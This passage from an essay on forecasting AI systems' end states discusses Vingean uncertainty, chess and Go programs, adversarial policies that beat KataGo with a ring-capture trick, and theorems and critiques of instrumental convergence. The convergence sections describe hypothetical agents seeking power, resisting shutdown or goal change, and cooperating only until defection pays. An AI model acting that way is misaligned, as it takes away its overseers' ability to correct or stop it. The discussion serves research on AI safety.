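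The figure of 240 overstates how many rules become easy to predict, because g may be about as complicated as f. Rule 105, for example, turns into rule 150. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so the halting problem applies to it. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 after one step, but this predicts only that the pattern 01010 never appears after the initial row. *Prediction* (2010) describes rule 110 as "relatively simple and predictable" from the right coarse-grained perspective, which is too strong a description of a result that Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call trivial.

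An undecidable system can still be predictable in some respects, and even one trivial prediction about it is enough to show this. It is easy to read the opposite into recent work such as *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will show irreducible and unpredictable behaviour. The cellular automaton Rule 110 is also irreducible, yet one fact about its whole future is easy to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* argues that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. Physics has more useful examples. *Prediction* notes that each molecule of air in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but a heating engineer can still work with the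 temperature and pressure.

Designers of AI systems need a projection that separates states of the world inside the target set from those outside it. Israeli and Goldenfeld instead accepted any projection that satisfied their equation, regardless of what it described. Nobody has shown that "acceptable to people" can be predicted without tracking the small details, as temperature can. Small deviations among gas molecules average out because the molecules have no aim, whereas an optimising system may search for the one small intervention that changes the result. But optimisation can also make an end state easier to foresee, because a system that steers towards a goal cancels disturbances on the way, as a thermostat does when someone opens a window.

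## Games in which the result is known and the moves are not

Board games offer a test of whether an optimising system's end state can be easier to foresee than its moves, because people have played programs stronger than themselves for decades and recorded the results. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay Yudkowsky first published in 2008, gives an everyday example of such foresight. A friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict each turn, but he is sure the car will reach the airport. He is sure because he believes his friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

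A forecast that a chess program will win relies on similar beliefs about the program's goal, its skill and how well it evaluates the positions it will face. The rules of chess define the goal, but people have sometimes been wrong about the other two.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how someone can be unsure of a stronger program's moves but confident of the result. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a club player assigns a probability to every move it might make. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities, so if the club player gives a knight move 30%, RandomBlue plays it 30% of the time. The club player's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

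A small invented example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that a position offers three plausible moves, A, B and C, and that exactly one of them wins while the other two lose. The club player can't work out which one wins, but he gives A a 50% chance, B 30% and C 20%. He trusts Deep Blue to find the winning move, so these are also his probabilities for what Deep Blue will play. Deep Blue then wins for certain. RandomBlue wins only if the move it draws happens to be the winning one, and the club player puts the probability of this at

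0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

If a game contains ten such positions and a single mistake loses it, RandomBlue gets through all ten about once in 16,000 games.

Now suppose the opponent plays C, the least expected move. If the opponent is Deep Blue, the club player learns that C was the winning move and that his own position is worse than he had hoped. If it is RandomBlue, the move is good news for him, because a random draw carries no information about the position and the chance that C wins is still 20%.

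A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold these two forecasts at once. It would calculate that B wins, say, and give B a probability of 100%. RandomBlue would then play B every time, as Deep Blue does. Deep Blue and RandomBlue differ because the club player knows the rules of chess but cannot work out all their consequences. His probabilities for the separate moves leave out his belief that Deep Blue's choice depends on facts about the position that he has not worked out.

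The gap also shrinks as the forecaster improves. *Expected Creative Surprises*, an earlier essay, used Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat, in place of the machine. In the comments, one reader suggests that a randomised player built from Kasparov's own forecasts of his moves would be extremely strong. Another objects that RandomBlue would never play a dreadful move, since the forecaster would give such a move no chance. This is true only of moves that the forecaster can recognise as dreadful, and the club player did not know which two of the three moves above to rule out.

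A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* compares Kasparov with a pinball machine. Knowing the probability that each bounce goes left or right is enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, but nobody can derive Kasparov's win from the probabilities of his moves alone. Predicting his win also requires a belief about how well he plays, and the prediction can be no more reliable than that belief.

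### Perfect play and surprising play

An endgame tablebase is a database that lists, for every chess position with only a few pieces, which side wins with perfect play, if either does, and how soon. Programmers build it backwards, starting with all the positions in which one side has been checkmated. They mark as wins the positions from which a player can checkmate in one move, then mark as losses those in which every move leads to a loss. They keep working back in this way until they find no new positions to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

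Tablebases now cover the more than 400 trillion chess positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. The longest known forced win among them takes 549 moves. Anyone can look up each move, but even experts cannot explain why it is right. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé wrote of a 262-move win found by the computer scientist Lewis Stiller that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

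Tablebases have also shown that experts were wrong about some results. From the 1850s, chess authors believed that a lone knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson calculated the whole endgame and found that the bishops win, although this can take up to 66 moves. This kind of foresight requires checking every case, so it quickly becomes impractical as pieces are added, and a game of chess begins with 32.

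Such a database is even less feasible for Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's network put the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. An observer who reasoned about AlphaGo as the club player does about Deep Blue would have taken the move as a bad sign for Lee. AlphaGo won the game.

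The same reasoning would have misled that observer two games later. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was one to which AlphaGo had also given a very low probability, and AlphaGo answered it badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of the company that built AlphaGo, said that the program made its mistake at move 79 but its estimate of its chances did not fall until about move 87. Several of its strange moves after that were bad, and Lee won. A strong player's surprising move is evidence of a good move only while the player understands the position.

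### Ratings and handicaps

Chess players have a standard formula for forecasting results. The Elo system gives each player a number based on past games. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula does not predict which moves either player will make.

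People can also forecast moves to some extent, if they have help from a stronger player. The model in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* gives each move a probability based on the player's Elo rating and on how the move's value compares with the values of the alternatives. A chess engine supplies these values, and engines on ordinary hardware are now "vastly stronger than all human players" (*Four Data Science Curveballs*). Nobody can get this help in forecasting the strongest engine's moves, because there is no stronger engine to supply the values.

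Ratings also depend on past results, so they do not show when a new program will overtake people. Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in 1996. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, recalls telling his artificial intelligence class afterwards that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans. Deep Blue won the rematch the following year. McDermott would presumably have agreed that a stronger program would beat a weaker human, but he was wrong about which of the two was stronger.

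Handicap games show how far a poor starting position restrains a stronger player. In 2016 the engine Komodo gave the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura small advantages, such as an extra pawn, and still won the four-game match 2.5–1.5. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it played without one of its knights. Developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained networks specifically for handicap games. These networks have beaten grandmasters in fast games while playing a knight down, so a handicap that restrains one engine may not restrain a later one.

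In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program. He started each game with two stones already on the board. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), many experts had said beforehand that even one win would be a success for him, and some analysts thought a human might need six stones. Shin put his chance of winning at about 10%, as Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026) reports. He lost the first game and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

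If Shin meant he had a 10% chance of winning each game, and the games were independent, his chance of winning at least two of the three was 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The experts had probably overestimated how large a handicap KataGo could overcome. But three games is a small sample, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap.

The broadcasters' win-probability model had forecast the opposite, giving Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of a game, with a lead of about 18.5 points. Go programs usually learn to estimate this from games between equally strong players. The experts looked at the same board and expected Shin to lose because they considered his opponent. The position alone is not enough to forecast the result, just as the probabilities for single moves are not enough to distinguish Deep Blue from RandomBlue.

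Shin also reduced the number of choices open to KataGo. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes how he steered the second game into a long standard sequence, which settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves. This left less room for KataGo to outplay him.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses the same handicap in an argument about AI in general. It suggests that a superhuman Go player might beat the best human despite giving away two stones, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might likewise talk its way out of confinement, or defeat the world's armies with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Shin's result shows that calling a player superhuman leaves open how large a disadvantage that player can overcome. It does not refute the argument, because KataGo did win one game and a future program may win all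 of them. In Go, people can find out how large a disadvantage a program can overcome by playing more games with different handicaps, but nobody has comparable trials for the other examples.

### Attacks on KataGo

Shin needed a head start, but some much weaker players can win without one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, and it succeeds even though it loses to human amateurs.

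KataGo learns by playing against itself. The attacking program instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers let it run KataGo's neural network on any position, so that it could predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead, but gave it no access to the network's weights. Because it began with random play and would have lost every game, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

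The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

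The researchers trained a second attacker against the protected version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training took. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against protected KataGo without search. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the attacker still won 95.7% of games against the protected version and 97.3% against the unprotected one. Even at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

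Elo ratings cannot represent these results. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the attacker would have to be rated both above and below the amateurs. Elo forecasts work when strength is roughly a single quantity, which had seemed a reasonable assumption for the best Go programs.

KataGo's own forecasts were as wrong as everyone else's. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server, and won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Arbital calls an agent efficient if it never makes a mistake that an observer can predict. Anyone who knows about the rings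 can predict KataGo's mistake, so KataGo is superhuman at Go but not efficient.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon lost almost every game against the new networks. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against a network from May 2023 that searched 4,096 positions per move.

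In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's developers' continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then learned to beat KataGo. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

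| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Defender gives away two stones; no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
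| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attackers it had already met, and more search sometimes helped a great deal, as in the fall from 81% to 4%. But each defended program lost often to at least one new attacker. Most of the successful attacks were further variations on the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to deal with, but the programs could not reliably apply what they had learned about one ring to the next. Tseng and colleagues think that a defence trained on enough different attacks might eventually succeed.

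The weakness also appears outside Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) repeated an earlier attack on ByteRL, a program that plays the card game Legends of Code and Magic. An attacker trained against a frozen copy of ByteRL settled at a win rate of 90.1%, with a peak of 97.0%.

The forecast "KataGo will win" was a good one for ordinary opponents, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring weakness in the years since KataGo's release in 2019. A defender could fairly say that the forecast was never meant to cover an opponent trained against a frozen copy of the program. But nobody had stated that restriction before the attack revealed it, and there was no sign in the long record of wins that it was needed. The weakness is also not limited to specially trained opponents, since people can learn to exploit it. The original attacker won 2.5% of its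 games against the vision transformer, which it had never played in training, when the transformer searched 512 positions per move.

People can still reason with Vingean uncertainty, predicting that a player will win without predicting its moves. But the attacks on KataGo show that this is safe only with evidence that the player is competent in the positions that will actually arise, and an opponent may be looking for positions where it isn't. After experiments with the attacker, people could forecast the result again, this time in the attacker's favour. They could not have worked this out from KataGo's rating.

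### Outside the board

KataGo's defeats were surprising, but a defeat was always one of the possible results. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easy to contain in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

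The novice's confidence about the wider world comes from knowing what the machine is connected to, not from anything about chess. Yudkowsky points out that even tic-tac-toe is simple only while the machine can do nothing but place noughts and crosses. If it could use its circuits as a radio transmitter, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent, the small number of squares would no longer limit what it could do. Every game takes place in the real world, and its rules bound the result only while the players can act solely through legal moves.

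Known rules also let people check a strategy they could not have invented. Nobody understands the 549-move win, but a beginner can play it through and see the checkmate. In the open world, people may not know all the relevant rules, so they may not recognise a winning plan when they see one. Yudkowsky's example is someone from the eleventh century looking at a drawing of an air conditioner. A designer who reviews a capable agent's plan may be in the same position.

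The rules of chess and Go also define what counts as winning, whereas the designers of a trained agent may not know what it is aiming at. Games can also be replayed safely. The estimate that an attacker beats KataGo 97% of the time comes from 1,000 games, none of which harmed anyone. If an agent can do irreversible damage, its designers may not be able to learn from a failure and try again.

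## Predicting the end state when the final goal is uncertain

The designers of an agent that acts in the open world may have to predict its results without knowing its goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepted that a very intelligent agent could have a goal as strange as counting the grains of sand on an island, but he gave three reasons why people could still predict some of its behaviour.

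### Design, inheritance and convergence

The most direct basis for a prediction is the system's design. If programmers can give an agent the goal they intend, and that goal stays the same while the agent learns or changes itself, the agent will pursue it, and greater intelligence will only make it more resourceful. People could make this forecast before the agent exists if they knew who was going to build it and what the builders wanted.

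We may also be able to predict an AI's motives if it inherits them from humans. If engineers copied a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, the copy might keep the original person's motives, though Bostrom warned that the copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. Nobody has made such a copy. Language models learn from people's writing, which is some reason to expect human-like habits, but much weaker evidence than a copied brain would be.

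The remaining ground for prediction requires almost no knowledge of the final goal. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate aims help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Such a forecast assumes that the agent has a final goal, that it reasons well enough to see what would help, and that the same things help with many goals in its situation. Bostrom thought these forecasts become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what serves its goal. If he is right, premise 3 is false for this kind of forecast.

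### Finding the goal of a trained system

People who propose to "just look at the system's goal" are relying on the system's design to predict its end state. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a utility function is either a summary of behaviour, a product of training that we can't infer from good performance, or a handwritten function of a kind that trained systems lack.

The inner alignment problem is the task of making the goal a system learns match the intended one. Researchers have not agreed on a solution.

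Engineers do write down an error function for a trained system, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For a language model, this is mostly how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. We can infer very little from that about what an agent built on the model would do with a bank account.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they rate highly. They see no reason to believe that the feedback will generalise correctly once the system is in use, and call the method "essentially worthless" as a response to the prediction problem. This goes too far, because feedback also improves a chatbot's answers to questions that raters never saw. Their doubt is better founded for situations unlike any in training, including those in which a system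 could do serious damage.

### Resources as a means to many ends

If many different goals lead to the same behavior, we can predict that behavior without knowing the system's goal. AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of almost any design would have certain "basic drives", tendencies that are present unless someone counteracts them. For example, a system built to produce as many paperclips as possible would try to keep itself running and resist changes to its goal, because it predicts that being destroyed or given a different goal would lead to fewer paperclips. It would also gather resources to make more paperclips.

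Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to fill in tax returns, but most do so because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of almost anything else they want. He added cognitive enhancement and better technology to the list of convergent aims. He also argued that a modest goal gives little protection. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as checking doesn't set back any of its goals.

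*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument about resources into theorems. Its model divides the universe into regions. The agent's actions in each region may use up or produce resources, and its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that produces more resources than it uses, as solar panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them.

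Suppose that people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without that region's resources, and v the best with them. If a cheap lunch in the region supplies these resources, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region whenever

v > u.

If the agent does care about the region, let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. Every optimal strategy still takes resources there whenever

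v > u + Δ.

In a toy version, each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit to flip a cell. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, not counting those in the region where people live. If that region starts as 0110 and the only other region as 0000, the agent burns all four cells in the first to flip all four in the second, and the universe ends as XXXX and 1111.

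Even if the agent gives the people's region some weight, it turns almost every cell there into a 1 or an X, whatever pattern the people wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful agent would either use up a region or rearrange it to suit its own values.

In the model, an agent that can collect more resources in space still gains by collecting them on Earth as well, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. This counts against the hopeful view that resources in space are so abundant that a powerful agent would ignore the Earth. By the paper's estimate, the living matter on an average square metre of land stores roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy. The agent in the model also trades only while trade brings in more than taking the resources by force, which counts against the hopeful view that intelligent agents will cooperate because trade is useful.

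The conclusions depend on some generous assumptions. The agent is nearly omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model represents self-preservation only crudely. Utility also depends only on the final state, so delay doesn't reduce it. An agent with a deadline for making paperclips might not build solar panels first.

### Power and the number of reachable end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal behaviour looks like across many goals. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function R gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted at a rate γ between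 0 and 1.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, measured by how well an agent could do from a state s on average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change the reward it gets there. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

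Suppose an agent must go left or right. Left leads to end state A, and right leads to a junction where it can choose end state B, C or D. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever. Each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A's reward averages 1/2, so the power of A is 1/2. At the junction the agent can pick the best of three end states, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4 (the highest of two would average 2/3), so the power of the junction is 3/4. Going right therefore leads to more power.

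For an agent that maximizes only its long-run average reward, going left is optimal only if A has the highest reward of the four end states. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions.

The result holds even if rewards are not drawn at random. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D, so that going left is best. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes, and left is best in only 6 of them. Turner and colleagues prove that when an environment has suitable symmetries, the action that keeps more options open is at least as good as the other in at least half of such rearrangements. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions.

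If A is the state of being switched off, the agent in the example usually avoids shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's own scoring.

Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their results assume optimal policies and a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and they do not establish when an agent that seeks power will take it away from others. The action that leads to more power is also not always optimal. In one of their environments, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the other to only 2/3, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions.

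The assumption of optimality also affects the definition of power. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could in principle pick the winning one, but we would not say they have the power to win. The same paper describes a branch with three end states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. An ordinary learner would have more usable options on a branch with two easily found end states.

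*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that policies be optimal. It requires only that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes. If the agent in the example heads for the best end state only 70% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin between left and right, it still goes right with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 67.5%. The prediction for trained systems remains conditional, holding "insofar as" their policies optimise the reward function used in training (*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

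### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion from similar reasoning. They think it is hard to predict exactly how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but easy to predict that it would if anyone built it with methods like today's. They argue that training gives developers little control over the goals a system ends up with, that very few goals are best served by keeping people alive, and that a superintelligence would achieve its goals even if people resisted.

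The distinction between predicting an end state and predicting the path to it is sound in itself, as chess programs and many physical processes show. For example, we can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, but not where each of its molecules will go.

We can be so sure the ice will melt because nearly all possible arrangements of its molecules lead to melting, and long experience supports this way of counting arrangements. The corresponding claim about AI is that nearly all goals lead to disaster. But nobody has observed a superintelligence, so we have no experience from which to judge which goals to count or how to weight them. Developers also try to shape a system's goals, whereas nobody arranges the molecules in a glass of water. If developers succeed even roughly, we can infer little about the system they build from the proportion of all possible goals that end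 badly.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that present methods are far too clumsy for this to help. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the ice cube example doesn't support it. The end state is easy to predict only if one already accepts that claim.

### Being useful and being worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions an inference in the convergence thesis. Bostrom claims that certain things would be useful for many goals and infers that many agents will pursue them. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is not going to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. To know whether an agent will pursue something, we need to know what pursuing it would require, the risks and the alternatives, as well as the benefits.

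One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the costs would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires. Under the orthogonality thesis, we aren't entitled to that assumption. This is a good answer for costs such as effort or boredom, but a weaker one for a plan that returns everything it uses. If solar panels return more energy than they take to build, an agent with almost any use for energy gains by building them, provided that it can wait.

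Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a function that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out. He supposes that this function is drawn at random from all such functions, and asks whether she is more likely to choose some acts than others. An act is convergent in his weak sense if the probability that she would choose it from n available acts is greater than 1/n.

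Some desires favour the opposite of what Bostrom predicts. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery. Gallow proves that whenever two acts in a one-off decision have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each of them, but he says this does not refute a thesis about what is likely.

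His probabilistic results are more interesting. He finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later. To illustrate the bias against chance, suppose Sia can have outcome W for certain, outcome X for certain, or a coin toss between Y and Z, and that she values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two of these numbers, and an average is less likely to be very high or very low than a single number. The coin toss is therefore the best of the three acts with probability 7/24, or about 29%, instead of a third.

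Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He concludes that instrumental rationality at best weakly supports the claim that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

The bias towards having more choices later is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, so they and Gallow disagree less about the mathematics than about what to call it. Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having power in any ordinary sense, although the two may overlap in particular decisions. The biases he does not find also partly reflect his model. If desires are random numbers attached to whole worlds, resources have no special role until the decision problem specifies that an agent can later turn them into many different things. Once it does, acquiring resources is one way to have more choices later, and the bias he accepts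 would apply.

Other philosophers have objected to other steps in the argument. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. Sharadin (2024) examines what it means for an act to "promote" a goal and argues that two accounts of promotion each weaken the case for the frightening conclusions.

### Whether an agent keeps its goal

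Gallow confirms only one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation, and other critics reject even that. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not neglect the means to any goal it has at the time. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips considers pressing a button that would make it want staples instead. Until the change happens, it still has the paperclip goal and has not yet failed to serve it, and afterwards it no longer has that goal.

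The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, the choice of suitable means to whatever ends an agent has. Southan and colleagues would class the objection that the agent ought to have kept its old goal as a demand of ends-rationality, which concerns the reasons for having one goal instead of another.

In online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied that people will probably build AI systems whose preferences preserve themselves. Such an agent, choosing at time t₀, tries to maximise

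E[Σ V₀(sₜ)],

the expected sum of the values of all future states sₜ, as judged by the values V₀ that it has at t₀. It will not press the button, because by its present standards a future full of staples is worth very little. The critic thinks we are likely to build systems like this because people are roughly like this themselves, and because nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that are not.

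The reply seems right about forecasting. Southan and colleagues address what rationality requires, but an agent can keep its goal without being required to, because it judges actions by their effects on what it values now. Their argument does show that goal preservation doesn't follow from intelligence alone but also depends on how the agent evaluates the future. An agent that cares only about its present step has no reason to protect its goal for the next one. Bostrom himself listed cases in which an agent might deliberately change its goal, for instance to become a partner that others can trust.

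### Goals that come from training

Both the theorems and the criticisms depend on counting goals, and the answer changes with which goals one counts. Gallow assumes that desires are random only for the sake of argument, and considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. Turner and colleagues give every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* counts only goals with a compact description, such as making diamonds or keeping a single button pressed.

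None of these describes what training produces. Training selects systems that perform well on their training examples, so the relevant set contains the goals that would produce good performance on those examples. It may include the intended goal, close approximations to it, and the red-paint robot's preference for red floors. Convergence might hold across most of this set, but nobody has proved it.

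A trained system might also have no final goal in the required sense. Gallow asks why a system would need any desires to play chess, write emails or direct air traffic. According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, the strength of the convergence argument depends on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have and how rational they are. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's models pursue any goal coherently.

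The defenders' best answer is that developers who reward systems for finishing long tasks may be pushing them towards the kind of agent that the theorems describe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also argue that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a powerful system that approximates one would very probably do the same if it could work out how.

But training may also leave a system with some concern for people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might want power but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They observe that states seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because states give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, this suggestion means that Δ is larger than v − u, so the condition for taking the resources fails. The theorem doesn't determine how large either quantity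 will be. The object of the concern also matters, since an agent that cares about people's region in the wrong way will rearrange it.

### Acting on the forecast that a system will seek resources

Suppose an agent asks the manager of a data centre for more servers. The manager expected a request like this because she knows the convergence thesis. But an agent that wants to finish its assigned research would make the same request as one that wants to escape its operators' control, so the request gives her no evidence about which kind she has.

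The forecast is more useful for choosing precautions that work whatever the goal is. The manager can set spending limits, keep records of access and make sure the agent cannot interfere with the off switch. She also has reason not to rely too heavily on the agent's good conduct. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once, even after a long record of cooperation.

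We can predict much less about the end state. In the example with left and right, suppose that going right leads to k end states instead of three. An agent with random rewards then goes right with probability k/(k + 1). With 999 end states on the right, we can be 99.9% sure that the agent will go right, but each of those end states has only a 0.1% probability. When power brings more options, we can predict more confidently that the agent will seek it, but less confidently what the agent will do with it.

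This prediction is enough for some decisions. Suppose the target set contains only A because the system must stay off when someone switches it off. Designers then have a strong reason not to build an agent with random rewards, even if they don't know which of the other 999 states it would choose. If some of those states are also acceptable, designers need to know more about the agent's goal before they can decide.

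They may even need to know the goal to tell which action seeks power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but warns that the claim may have limited predictive value because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. The manager's agent might have to choose between more servers, which give it more power if it wants to prove theorems, and access to a laboratory, which gives it more if it wants to make new molecules. If the manager can guard only one, knowing that the agent will seek power is not enough for her to decide which.

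## Systems that change themselves or build successors

Even if the data centre manager finds out what her agent is aiming at, her forecast will hold only while the agent keeps that aim. An agent capable of self-modification, meaning it can change its own code, weights or goals, or build a successor, may have a different aim next year.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, think that engineers, rather than designing a superintelligence directly, will probably build a less capable system that then improves itself or creates something more capable. Whether the result is acceptable would depend on how well the first system reasons about the changes it makes, so that system, like its designers, would need to foresee where those changes lead.

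### Approving a successor without knowing its actions

According to Vinge's principle, a parent system cannot work out in advance what a smarter successor would do in every situation. The parent therefore has to vet the successor in more abstract terms. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

They contrast a drone with an artificial general that runs an entire war. Existing methods of program verification might show that the drone will obey certain rules of engagement. The general would have far more freedom to devise strategies, and nobody could verify it by checking every order it might give. Testing a successor in a simplified setting also has a weakness. In an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, a search program had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals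 from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would not have included this solution.

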